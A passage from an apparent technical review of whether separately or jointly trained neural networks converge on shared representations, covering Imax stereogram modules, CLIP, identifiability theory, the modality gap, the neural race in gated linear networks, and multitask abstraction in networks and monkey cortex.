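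*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* formalizes this concern. A table of activity depends on both the trained model and its inputs, so an explanation of alignment based only on the models is probably incomplete. For example, if the inputs fall into a few obvious groups, any two competent networks will separate those groups, and their similarity scores will be high regardless of how they handle finer distinctions.

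*Back into Plato's Cave* tested one part of the objection, the assumption that each picture has exactly one caption. The researchers used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each text. The nearest-neighbour score fell as they added captions per picture or pictures per text. They do not treat this as proof that the models disagree. When several pictures share one caption, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture of the same thing, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption of something else. The standard score counts this as a mismatch even if both models have organised the material sensibly.

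Phillip Isola, senior author on the Platonic hypothesis paper, accepts that the question is far from settled and that no single paper can test every picture and sentence. But he finds the cases where models converge more informative than the cases where they do not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that a common pattern explains more than a list of differences.

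This reply works if the hypothesis is only that networks with different training can arrive at some of the same structure. One well-controlled dataset is enough to support that, and the Wikipedia pairs do. But favourable datasets cannot establish the stronger claim that networks are approaching a single representation of reality, because reality also includes the material that is hard to translate.

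## Modules trained to agree about one scene

Networks trained separately end up partly alike, but translating one network's activity into another's usually requires a fitted map. A more direct way to produce a common code is to reward two modules for giving the same output when they receive different views of one source, such as neighbouring parts of an image or a picture and its caption. This training needs no labelled data, because each module's output is the other's target.

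### Depth from random dots

An early demonstration used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images, one for each eye, that look like scattered dots. Both images contain the same dots, but each dot is shifted sideways between them by an amount that depends on the depth of the surface there. This shift, called the disparity, is the only clue to depth, and detecting it requires comparing the two images.

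Becker and Hinton (1992), in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, gave each module a patch of the left image and the corresponding patch of the right. A second module received the neighbouring patches. The dots differ from one patch to the next, but depth usually changes little, so two modules that respond to depth can agree and two that respond to particular dots cannot. If *a* and *b* are the modules' outputs and V is the variance over the training examples, the modules learn to maximise

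$$I=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{V(a+b)}{V(a-b)}$$

Suppose each output is the same signal, with variance 1, plus its own independent noise, with variance 0.25. In the sum, the signal doubles, so its variance is 4, and the two noises add 0.5. In the difference, the signal cancels and only the noise variance of 0.5 remains. The ratio of the two variances is 4.5/0.5 = 9, so *I* = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Becker and Hinton explain in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities* that, for Gaussian signals and noise, *I* is the information that the average of the two outputs carries about the signal. In this example, one output carries less information about the other, about 0.51 nats.

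The modules learned to output depth without receiving any depth values. A larger network also learned to predict each module's output from a weighted sum of its four nearest neighbours' outputs. For surfaces that follow a cubic curve, the ideal weights are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167, and the network learned −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. A fixed linear rule could therefore combine the outputs of different modules, which is good evidence that they shared a code. For surfaces with sudden breaks, Becker and Hinton added five competing predictors. One came to handle unbroken surfaces, and the other four each handled a break in a different place.

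The stereograms made this easier than it would be in a natural scene, because neighbouring patches shared only their disparity. cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, an informal reproduction with simpler one-dimensional images and a slightly different formula, shows why that matters. Its two modules saw strips with the same disparity but independently drawn dots. When the strips shared some dots at their boundary, the modules could agree by encoding those dots instead of depth. The modules also received products of left and right pixels as ready-made inputs. A network that received only the raw pixels was still near *I* = 0 after 1,500 training passes.

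Even with independent dots, what the modules agreed about varied between runs. Over five runs from different starting weights, the correlation between the two modules' outputs was between 0.89 and 0.94. In three runs, the outputs mainly followed disparity, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.80. In a fourth, which had the highest agreement, they followed the absolute value of disparity best, so they indicated the surface's distance from the plane of fixation but not whether it was nearer or farther. In the fifth, they followed a mixture of disparity and its absolute value.

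Modules from separate training runs also provide an uncoupled control. Reversing the sign of both outputs leaves *I* unchanged, so one pair of modules may output high values for near surfaces and another pair for far ones. RSA would score these two pairs as identical because the reversal preserves every distance, but a module from one pair would output reversed depths relative to a module from the other. Any pair trained on these images might learn something about depth, but a shared sign convention must therefore come from training the modules together.

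The method was harder to apply to object categories. Becker reports in *JPMAX* that a version for discrete categories, which rewarded agreement between successive moments, very often got stuck in poor solutions. Her replacement specified in advance how the outputs of two groups of units should co-occur. It learned to tell circles, squares and triangles apart wherever they appeared, and reached equivalent solutions in all five runs. But the specification contained three blocks of units, one for each class the network was supposed to find. The results were also disappointing for images with more than one shape.

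Becker and Hinton proposed agreement between modules as a more plausible account of perceptual learning than training with an external teacher. *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks* (2025) returns to this idea with simulated networks that supervise one another, and suggests that parallel subnetworks in the brain may learn the same way.

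### Agreement without collapse

The simplest objective would be to minimise the squared difference between the two outputs. Becker and Hinton found that this usually makes both modules produce the same constant for every input, so their outputs agree perfectly but carry no information. Shrinking the outputs does not improve the ratio in *I*, because halving both of them divides the numerator and the denominator by four. Yuille, Smirnakis and Xu, in *Bayesian Self-Organization*, restate the method as two pressures, one that makes the outputs equal and one that keeps them varied. Later methods differ mainly in how they keep the outputs varied.

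Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, trained on two distorted versions of each photograph, for example with different crops and colours. The method correlates every output in one copy of the network with every output in the other across a batch of photographs. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between output *i* in the first copy and output *j* in the second, the loss is

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

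The first term rewards agreement between corresponding outputs, and the second discourages different outputs from repeating the same information. Zbontar and colleagues tested each term by training a linear classifier on the finished network's features. The classifier identified 71.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly when the network had been trained with both terms, 57.3 per cent with the agreement term alone, and 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing, with the second term alone. The agreement term alone still produced useful features, presumably because a correlation is divided by the outputs' variance, so a network cannot score well by producing a constant output. The two copies share all their weights, however, so this experiment cannot show how modules with separate parameters come to agree.

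CLIP does have separate encoders, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training both from scratch on pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. Its loss is contrastive, meaning that it compares each true pair with false ones. Take a batch of *N* pairs and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture *i* and text *j*. The loss is

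$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right text for picture *i*, and the second is the probability of choosing the right picture for text *i*. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. If each encoder gives the same output for every input, all the similarities are equal and the loss is ln *N* (0.69 for two pairs), the same as for guessing. If the two true pairs instead have a similarity of 0.8, the false ones 0.2, and τ is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.002.

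Joint training gives the encoders a code that both can use. In Sarkar's caption-matching test, CLIP with no fitted map did far better than two separately trained models linked by a fitted rotation. The comparison exaggerates the effect of joint training, though, because the models also differed in size, design and training data. A cleaner control would train CLIP's two encoders separately on the same pictures and texts.

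### What the encoders provably recover

Several theorems describe what two encoders must learn if training succeeds completely. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) divides the hidden variables behind two views of an image into content, which is identical in both, and style, which can differ. The encoder minimises the squared distance between its outputs for the two views while keeping those outputs as varied as possible. At the optimum, its output is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) extends the result to separate encoders for different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, where each kind may have hidden variables that the other lacks.

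The guarantee depends on assumptions that real data often violate:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both views have exactly the same content | Some captions are wrong or belong to other pictures |
| Everything else varies between the views | Neighbouring patches may share dots as well as depth |
| Each view determines all its hidden variables | Objects in photographs hide one another |
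| The encoders are smooth, with the right number of outputs | Nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has |
| Training reaches the optimum with unlimited data | Real training stops early and uses a finite sample |

The stereograms show why the theorem's smoothness condition matters. If disparity is evenly distributed between −3 and 3, its absolute value is evenly distributed between 0 and 3. Two modules that output the absolute value can therefore agree as well as two that output disparity itself and, after rescaling, vary as much. The theorem excludes this solution only because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which a real network can closely approximate.

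*Beyond DAGs* (2024) disputes the first assumption. It replaces the shared variables with a separate set for each kind of data and assumes only that the two sets are associated. It also notes that the earlier work relied mainly on simulations and identified the hidden variables only up to a nonlinear invertible map.

Where the theorem applies, the two encoders have a common code, because a squared distance of zero means that both compute the same *h*(*c*), and a common referent, the content. But the theorem does not guarantee that the code is abstract. It specifies the code only up to an invertible map, and the flipped arrangement of red and blue shapes in the first section is an invertible recoding of the grid. The theorem is therefore consistent with either arrangement, although only the grid is abstract. A second pair of encoders, trained separately, could also learn a different *h*, and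 there might then be no linear map from one pair's code to the other's.

### Natural latents

Two learners may also predict the same observations with models that contain different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell study when the variables in one model are guaranteed to have a translation in the other. A natural latent for two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, is a hidden variable that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once the value of the latent is known. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines the latent.

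Disparity comes close to meeting both conditions in the version of the stereogram experiment with independent dots. Each strip alone nearly determines the disparity, and once the disparity is known, one strip gives no further information about the other. The absolute value of disparity is redundant but does not mediate between the strips, because they also share the direction of the shift. This helps explain why modules trained to agree did not always learn the full disparity. Two modules can agree on any redundant variable, even one that omits part of what their inputs share.

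To see why translation works, suppose the first learner's latent *R* is redundant, meaning that it is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. Suppose the second learner's latent *M* mediates, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *M*. Because the learners make the same predictions about the observations, *R* has the same distribution in the second learner's model. Given *M*, any function of *X*₁ is independent of any function of *X*₂. *R* is both, so given *M* it is independent of itself, which is possible only if *M* determines its value. A natural latent is both redundant and mediating, so if each learner has one, each latent determines the other and translation works in both directions.

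The conclusion also holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. If each observation alone leaves at most ε nats of uncertainty about *R*, and the observations share δ nats of information once *M* is known, then *M* leaves at most 2ε + δ nats of uncertainty about *R*.

*Natural Latents* also shows that a learner's latent that does not meet these conditions is not guaranteed to have an equivalent in every other successful model. The natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant, so Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in systems that have limited internal bandwidth or must work even when individual inputs are lost. This is a reason to look for natural latents in trained networks, but it does not prove that the networks contain them.

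The guaranteed translation may also be complicated, since it is a function but not necessarily a linear one. A shared natural latent therefore gives two learners the same referent but does not guarantee a common code in the sense of model stitching. The learners still have to find the translation, and to communicate, they must work out which words refer to which latents.

### The modality gap

CLIP's two encoders produce different outputs for a picture and its caption, although the identifiability theorems would lead one to expect the same output. Picture and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the common space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

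The contrastive loss permits such a gap because it depends on differences between similarities, whereas the theorems use the distance itself. Start with two encoders that have no gap, and let *x* and *y* be their embeddings of a picture and a text, each of length 1. Multiply both by √(1 − *g*²), then add one more coordinate, equal to *g* for every picture and −*g* for every text. The embeddings still have length 1, but the similarity of a picture and a text is now

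$$s=(1-g^2)\,x\cdot y-g^2$$

The subtracted *g*² is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the fractions of the loss. The factor 1 − *g*² acts like a higher temperature, and training can undo this by lowering τ, which returns the loss to exactly what it was without the gap. With *g* = 0.6, the similarity of a perfectly matched picture and text falls from 1 to 0.28, but the ranking of texts by similarity to each picture stays the same.

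This explains how a gap can persist but not how it arises, which researchers dispute. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap in 2022, traced it to initialisation. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two networks with different random weights have different cones. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several later explanations, including the contrastive loss itself, mismatched pairs combined with the temperature, too little training, and captions that contain less information than their pictures. However, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments that ruled out both initialisation and differences in the data as the cause of CLIP's gap, and concludes that the field still lacks a mechanistic account.

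The same paper describes an earlier finding that moving the two clouds of embeddings closer together increases the loss when some pairs are mismatched and the temperature is low. The example above suggests that this happens because, at a fixed temperature, a smaller *g* makes the model more confident in its choices, and confident choices greatly increase the loss when the caption belongs to another picture.

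The effect of the gap depends on how the embeddings are used. In the example, searching for captions with a picture works as well as before. But when a caption is used to search a mixed collection of pictures and texts, an unrelated text can rank above the matching picture. The picture scores 0.28, while a text whose original similarity to the caption was only 0.1 scores 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36, or about 0.42. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about vision–language models in general. It finds that the gap is mainly a separation of the averages along roughly one direction, and that the effect of changing it depends on how the embeddings are read out.

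To the extent that the gap is a constant shift, it is weak evidence against shared representation, because one module could use the other's code after adding a constant. RSA compares items only within each module, and CKA subtracts the averages first, so neither would detect the shift. However, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that two groups tried to remove the gap and both found that performance could get worse. One group moved one kind of embedding towards the other by a constant, and the second deleted the few dimensions most responsible for the gap.

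Changing the training has worked better for some tasks. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites experiments in which closing the gap particularly helped with matching images to texts, while accuracy at classifying images depended more on how evenly the embeddings filled the space than on the size of the gap. A pure shift like the one in the example would not change the ranking of captions, so the improvements in matching probably also came from other changes in the embeddings. In one of the training methods that *ViCLIP-OT* describes, the image and text encoders share some of their weights, which couples them in a second way, in addition to the reward for agreement.

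## Why shared pathways learn shared representations

Networks with shared parts often develop a shared representation, and the best-developed explanation is that one is faster to learn. Two modules can, however, share weights without sharing a representation. If an image encoder and a text encoder both feed into one large layer, each could use a different half of the layer's neurons. The network might solve its training tasks equally well, but whatever the layer learned from pictures would be useless for text.

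### Gated deep linear networks

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derive this explanation for gated deep linear networks. The neurons in these networks only add up weighted inputs, but each layer and each connection between layers also has a gate, which multiplies the activity passing through it. In the examples below, a gate of 1 lets activity through and a gate of 0 blocks it. The activity of layer *v* is

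$$h_v=g_v\sum_{q\to v}g_q W_q h_{s(q)}$$

where the sum covers the connections *q* that lead into *v*, *W* is a connection's table of weights, *s*(*q*) is the layer that the connection comes from, and the *g*s are the gates. The gates can change from one input to the next, so the network can compute nonlinear functions even though each open pathway is linear. The experimenter chooses the gates in advance, and training changes only the weights.

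This makes the mathematics tractable, and the networks can still behave like ordinary ones. Saxe and colleagues gave a gated network four pathways, one for each input in the "exclusive or" problem, which no purely linear network can solve. The network's predicted learning curve closely matched that of a standard network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative.

### The routing task

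The main example is a network with *M* input domains and *M* output domains. A domain is a separate bank of neurons, such as the neurons for one sense or one kind of response. Each input domain has its own weights into a hidden layer. A single weight matrix connects this layer to a second hidden layer, and each output domain has its own weights out of that second layer. On every trial, the gates open one input domain and one output domain, while the connection between the hidden layers stays open. The network has to produce the same list of features for an item whichever domains are open.

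The simulations used seven input domains, seven output domains and four items. Each input domain was trained with only four of the output domains (*K* = 4), so training covered 28 of the 49 possible routes.

The layers learn at different speeds because they lie on different numbers of routes. All *KM* trained routes pass through the middle matrix, so it gets a learning signal on every trial. Only *K* of them pass through any one input or output matrix, so it gets a signal on a fraction *K*/*KM* = 1/*M* of the trials, which was one in seven in the simulations.

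Saxe and colleagues turn this count into equations for the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix amplifies activity along particular directions. Under suitable starting conditions each direction learns independently, so one number per layer is enough to follow it. Let *B*₁ be this number for the input and output matrices, which start out equal, and *B*₂ the number for the middle matrix. Then

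$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{1}{M}B_1B_2E,\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=B_1^2E,\qquad E=S-B_1^2B_2D$$

Here *S* is the strength of the correlation between inputs and correct outputs along this direction, *D* is the variance of the inputs, τ is a time constant, and *E* is the remaining error, which reaches zero when learning is complete.

Multiplying the first equation by 2*MB*₁ and the second by 2*B*₂ gives both the same right-hand side, 2*B*₁²*B*₂*E*. *MB*₁² and *B*₂² therefore grow at the same rate, so their difference, *MB*₁² − *B*₂², never changes. If all the weights start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, and *B*₂ ends up about √*M* times as large as *B*₁. With seven domains the ratio is 2.65, whatever the value of *K*. If *S*/*D* is 1, for example, *B*₁ ends at about 0.72 and *B*₂ at about 1.91. Simulations that started from small random weights came close to the predicted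 ratio, particularly for the larger singular values.

### The race between pathways

The calculation assumes that all the domains use the same directions in the middle layers. But the network could give each route its own pathway through those layers and still make no errors. To find out why it doesn't, Saxe and colleagues compared networks in which *P* routes share each hidden pathway and all *M*² routes are trained. The factor 1/*M* in the equation for *B*₁ becomes √*P*/*M*², and the equation for *B*₂ gains a factor of *P*/*M*².

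With ten domains and no sharing (*P* = 1), both factors are 1/100. With full sharing (*P* = 100), they are 1/10 for the outer layers and 1 for the middle. If all the singular values start equal and very small, the equations imply that full sharing shortens the slow early phase of learning by a factor of about 24. A large network contains many possible shared and unshared pathways, all of which reduce the same error. The pathways that serve the most routes grow first, and once they have removed the error, almost none is left to drive learning in the others. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race.

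In the simulations with seven domains, each item produced the same internal pattern whichever input domain it came from. The network also gave the correct output on the 21 routes left out of training. This is a strict test of a common code because each untrained route joins an input module to an output module it was never trained with, much as model stitching does, but without fitting a map between them. The modules also have a common referent, since the pattern identifies the item and carries no information about the domain.

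Saxe and colleagues add that the patterns matched even for input domains that never trained with a common output. These simulations cannot show that, because each input domain trained with four of the seven outputs, so any two domains had at least one in common.

Training does not always produce shared representations. In simulations with ten domains, the untrained routes worked reliably only when training covered about 40 per cent of all routes. With fewer, the shared solution's advantage in learning speed was too small. In experiments with real images, Saxe and colleagues made 40 or 100 input domains by rotating the images or scrambling their pixels, and the same number of output domains by shuffling the labels. This gave up to 10,000 tasks based on handwritten digits and 1,600 based on small colour photographs. In both cases, accuracy on untrained routes approached accuracy on trained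 ones once training covered about 40 per cent of all routes. About 25 per cent was enough in versions of the digit experiments with leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply a negative input by 0.01 instead of replacing it with zero.

### The condition of small initial weights

When the initial weights were large, the networks still learned every trained route, but each input domain kept its own internal pattern and the untrained routes failed. Large random weights already provide many different features, so small adjustments can solve the task without reorganising the hidden layers. Researchers call this lazy learning, in contrast to the rich learning that occurs when the initial weights are small.

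These failed networks had the same wiring, gates and training routes as the successful ones, so sharing a layer does not by itself produce a common code. The scale of the initial weights alone can determine whether a shared representation forms, so experimenters who compare coupled and uncoupled networks should match that scale.

### How abstraction rises and fades

In the routing task, an item's pattern became independent of the domain it came from. Yang and colleagues (2026) derive exactly when a variable such as shape similarly becomes independent of colour in a linear network with one hidden layer. They assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer.

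Their solution compares two patterns of variation among the red and blue squares and circles. The first, shape, separates squares from circles. The second, the interaction, separates "red square or blue circle" from the other two items. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, the abstraction score from the first section is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The grid has no interaction, so ν is 0 and α is 1. With one neuron per item, the two strengths are equal, so ν is 1 and α is 0.

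The score at the end of training depends only on this ratio in the inputs (ν with subscript *x*) and in the target outputs (subscript *y*):

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Abstraction therefore becomes perfect if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. If instead the inputs have one neuron per item (ν = 1) and the targets have a weak interaction (ν = 0.25), the final score is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

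The score can be much higher earlier in training. At first, each pattern of variation grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate set by its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. In this example, the rate for shape is four times the rate for the interaction. If the initial weights are tiny, shape becomes prominent while the interaction is still negligible, and α comes close to 1. Shape then grows more slowly, the interaction catches up, and α falls towards one third. If the distance between squares and circles stays at four times the noise, then by the formula in the first section, a classifier trained on red items would misclassify about 2 per cent of blue items when α is close to 1 and about 25 per cent when it is close to one third.

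The network stays near perfect abstraction for a time that increases with the logarithm of 1/κ, where κ is the scale of the initial representation. With small enough initial weights, abstraction could look permanent in any training run of realistic length. With very large initial weights, the abstraction score barely exceeds its final value. A study that measures two modules only at the end of training could therefore miss an abstraction that both had earlier.

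Depth also has an effect. In a linear network with *L* hidden layers, the final score in the last layer satisfies

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\infty=\frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x+\frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$$

where α with subscripts *x* and *y* is the score of the inputs and of the targets. In the example these scores are 0 and 0.6. One hidden layer gives a final score of 0.33, and eight give 0.55. Adding layers brings the representation closer to the abstraction of the targets, and when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, later layers are also more abstract than earlier ones.

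Nonlinear neurons change part of this account. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common types of nonlinearity can lower a positive abstraction score but cannot raise it. With ReLU neurons, the outcome also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets without any interaction guarantee perfect final abstraction in the linear theory, but in the ReLU case that Yang and colleagues solve, they do so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape.

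### Abstraction from many tasks

The targets in that theory could describe several tasks at once, such as naming an item's shape and naming its colour. Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied how many tasks a network must be trained on before it represents the underlying variables abstractly (*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*).

In their experiments, one network tangled five continuous variables together, spreading them over roughly 200 dimensions with about 4 per cent of its neurons active at a time. A second network received this activity and learned several yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary, so its answer usually depended on all five variables. The tasks shared hidden layers but had separate output weights.

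Johnston and Fusi measured abstraction in the last hidden layer by training a linear classifier on a new task with inputs from one half of the space, then testing it on the other half. In a stricter test, they used a linear regression to predict the value of a variable in the half it had not been trained on. They trained ten networks for each number of tasks. The table gives the number of tasks at which the classifier exceeded 90 per cent accuracy and the regression exceeded an *r*² of 0.8, meaning it accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance.

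| Training tasks | Classifier | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |
| Each task covers only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

With a single task, the hidden layer kept little more than the one direction the task needed. With ten tasks, the answers were correlated because they all depended on the same five variables. Johnston and Fusi show that training strengthens a part of the hidden activity with about as many dimensions as there are tasks or variables, whichever is fewer. A network with ten tasks and five variables therefore learns a representation of about five dimensions that serves every task. The regression result is more surprising because the training answers never included the variables' actual values.

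Johnston and Fusi also tested a case equivalent to the failed routing networks. They replaced the flat boundaries with a grid whose cells they assigned to "yes" or "no" at random, so the answers to one task were almost useless for predicting the answers to another. The tasks shared as much of the network as before, but the networks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the five variables. Networks that learned 15 flat-boundary tasks along with more than 45 grid tasks still developed one. A shared layer therefore needs some tasks with common structure to learn an abstract representation, but most of its tasks can lack that structure.

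The result held when the networks learned from rewards instead of correct answers, with about ten tasks. It also held for pictures of simple shapes and chairs, though another network trained to recognise objects had processed these pictures first. It was weaker for inputs so tangled that even a classifier trained on the whole space did poorly.

### Reusing the same dynamics

Recurrent networks can perform tasks that require holding or transforming information over time, because their neurons feed back into one another. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on 15 tasks taken from neuroscience experiments. In one task, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay, and then responds in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction.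 An extra input, the rule input, specifies which task to perform.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same once the network reaches them. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because each position on the ring corresponds to an angle. They call such a structure, together with the dynamics around it, a dynamical motif. To check whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's and tracked the fixed points. In networks trained on both versions of the memory task, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up. The networks used the same ring to store the direction in both tasks, but the stimulus placed activity on it differently.

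Similar groups of tasks used overlapping activity across 48 combinations of network design and training settings, with three networks for each. Tasks with unusual requirements, such as responding immediately when two stimuli match, tended to have their own motifs. Silencing a cluster of neurons mainly damaged the tasks that relied on the corresponding motif, so the networks also divided the work among their neurons.

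Driscoll and colleagues showed that reuse helps networks learn new tasks. They trained networks of 256 neurons on some tasks, froze the weights, and then trained only the 256 new weights that carried the rule input for the "anti" memory task. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one that required the "anti" response and one that required memory, learned the new task about as fast as networks that had learned all 14 others. Networks that had never learned an "anti" task learned it much more slowly and less reliably.

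Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still reused their motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not seem to explain the sharing. The neural race predicts this, because shared pathways win by learning faster, and they would still learn faster in a larger network. Driscoll and colleagues did not test the race directly, but they suggest that gradient descent may contribute to the sharing alongside the structure of the tasks. Their method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at ruling it out, because fixed points that break up along one path between two rule inputs might stay intact along another.

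In other recurrent networks too, whether tasks share representations depends more on how similar their computations are than on how many tasks there are. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Activity for four of the tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces. Activity for the fifth, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, lay in a nearly separate subspace.

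### Larger networks

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by current standards. The neural race in a routing network also depends on gates that specify exactly which modules to connect, and Saxe and colleagues leave open how a network might find suitable gates itself. Driscoll and colleagues' networks partly fill this gap, since they received only a label for each task and learned which dynamics to use. But they had just a few hundred neurons, and their tasks had obvious common parts.

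Yang and colleagues tested several of their predictions in small ResNets, a standard type of image network that departs from most of the theory's assumptions. The networks learned from pictures of three-dimensional objects that came in two shapes and two colours and varied in details such as size and orientation. Over 20 runs, networks with larger initial weights reached lower peak abstraction, deeper networks had higher final abstraction, and later layers were more abstract than earlier ones. The qualitative predictions about training therefore extend beyond linear networks.

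The evidence from large models is narrower. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear step just before the layer they were measuring. Abstraction of shape stayed the same or improved in every layer. They also tested the language model Gemma 4 on 18 concepts, each with 80 pairs of words such as "man" and "hombre". Removing the step improved abstraction for all 18 concepts. A linear classifier generalised at least as well for 17 of them, although the average gain was only about 1 percentage point.

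These experiments support the claim that nonlinearities weaken abstraction in trained networks, but they do not show how the directions arose during training. Testing that in a large model would require training several copies from initial weights of different scales, and testing the race would also require withholding some combinations of inputs and tasks. Language models' targets are also noisier than hand-made labels because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable, and under the theory, abstraction could remain imperfect even after unlimited training.

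### Shared subspaces in monkey cortex

Brains are large networks that learn many tasks, and some of their areas also reuse representations. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks with overlapping parts. The monkeys saw an object that varied in shape and colour, and responded by looking at one of four targets arranged on two diagonal axes.

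| Task | Feature to judge | Response axis |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | 1 |
| C1 | Colour | 1 |
| C2 | Colour | 2 |

C1 thus combines the colour judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1. The monkeys got no cue when the task changed, so they had to work it out from their rewards. The experimenters recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 239 in a visual area of the temporal lobe, 149 each in the frontal eye fields and the striatum, and 64 in the parietal cortex.

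In the prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to read colour from activity during C2 also worked during C1, from 65 milliseconds after the object appeared. A classifier trained during C1 also worked during C2. Because the two tasks required different eye movements, the classifiers could not have been reading only the planned response. A classifier for the eye movement also transferred between S1 and C1. During C1, the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the strength of the later movement signal along axis 1, but not along axis 2. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to pass information from one reusable subspace to another, with the current task determining which ones it connects.

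The code for colour transferred between tasks more weakly and later in three other areas: the frontal eye fields, the parietal cortex and the temporal area. The parietal result is less certain because the sample was small. In the striatum, the colour code did not transfer detectably, although a classifier could read colour there within a single task. The code for eye movements transferred in all five areas.

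Both colour tasks used the same objects, so similar visual input could make a colour classifier transfer even if the tasks had not shaped the code. The weaker transfer in the visual area counts against this as a full explanation. A change within blocks of trials also counts against it. As the monkeys discovered that C1 had replaced S1, accuracy in decoding colour from the shared subspace rose from 64 to 69 per cent, although the kinds of objects they saw had not changed. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports a more direct comparison in a task with pairs of tones. The medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex used a common subspace for memories during the task, but a classifier trained on that activity could not decode the memory of a tone in a passive version of the task.

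Tafazoli and colleagues did not test monkeys that had learned only one of the tasks, so their experiment cannot show that learning several tasks created the common code. They suggest that constant switching between tasks may have favoured it, since earlier studies often found separate codes for separate tasks. Some evidence suggests that reuse extends to new combinations in humans, as it did in the routing network. According to the review *Cognitive Control*, people can follow a new combination of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt, and classifiers trained on brain scans from familiar tasks can identify the same components in new ones. Those scans also came from the lateral prefrontal cortex.

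## When modules specialise instead

In the neural race account, shared pathways learn faster and come to dominate because many tasks train them at once. Modules may divide the work instead when they have different inputs, little capacity, or tasks that interfere with one another. Experimenters can vary these conditions separately in small networks, but in large language models they mostly have to measure the division of work once training is over.

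### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

Béna and Goodman designed a task in which a network receives two digits and has to return one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if one is odd and one is even. The modules need to exchange only one bit, which is whether a digit is odd or even, while the digit's identity would take about 3.3 bits. In the main experiment, each module had 25 recurrent neurons, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction.

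The experimenters measured specialisation in three ways. They froze the trained network and trained a new network to recognise each digit from one module's activity (probing). They silenced one module and measured how much harder each digit became to recognise (ablation). They also checked how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed (correlation). Each measure gives a value *m*ⱼₖ for the link between module *j* and digit *k*, rescaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. The overall specialisation is

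$$F=\tfrac{1}{2}\left|(m_{00}-m_{01})-(m_{10}-m_{11})\right|$$

Suppose a probe on either module correctly identifies that module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 55 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, so *F* is 0.4.

Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when the structural modularity Q was above 0.4, which for these modules means fewer than about 70 connections in each direction. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Moderate structural separation therefore did not produce strong specialisation, even in a task that seems ideal for it.

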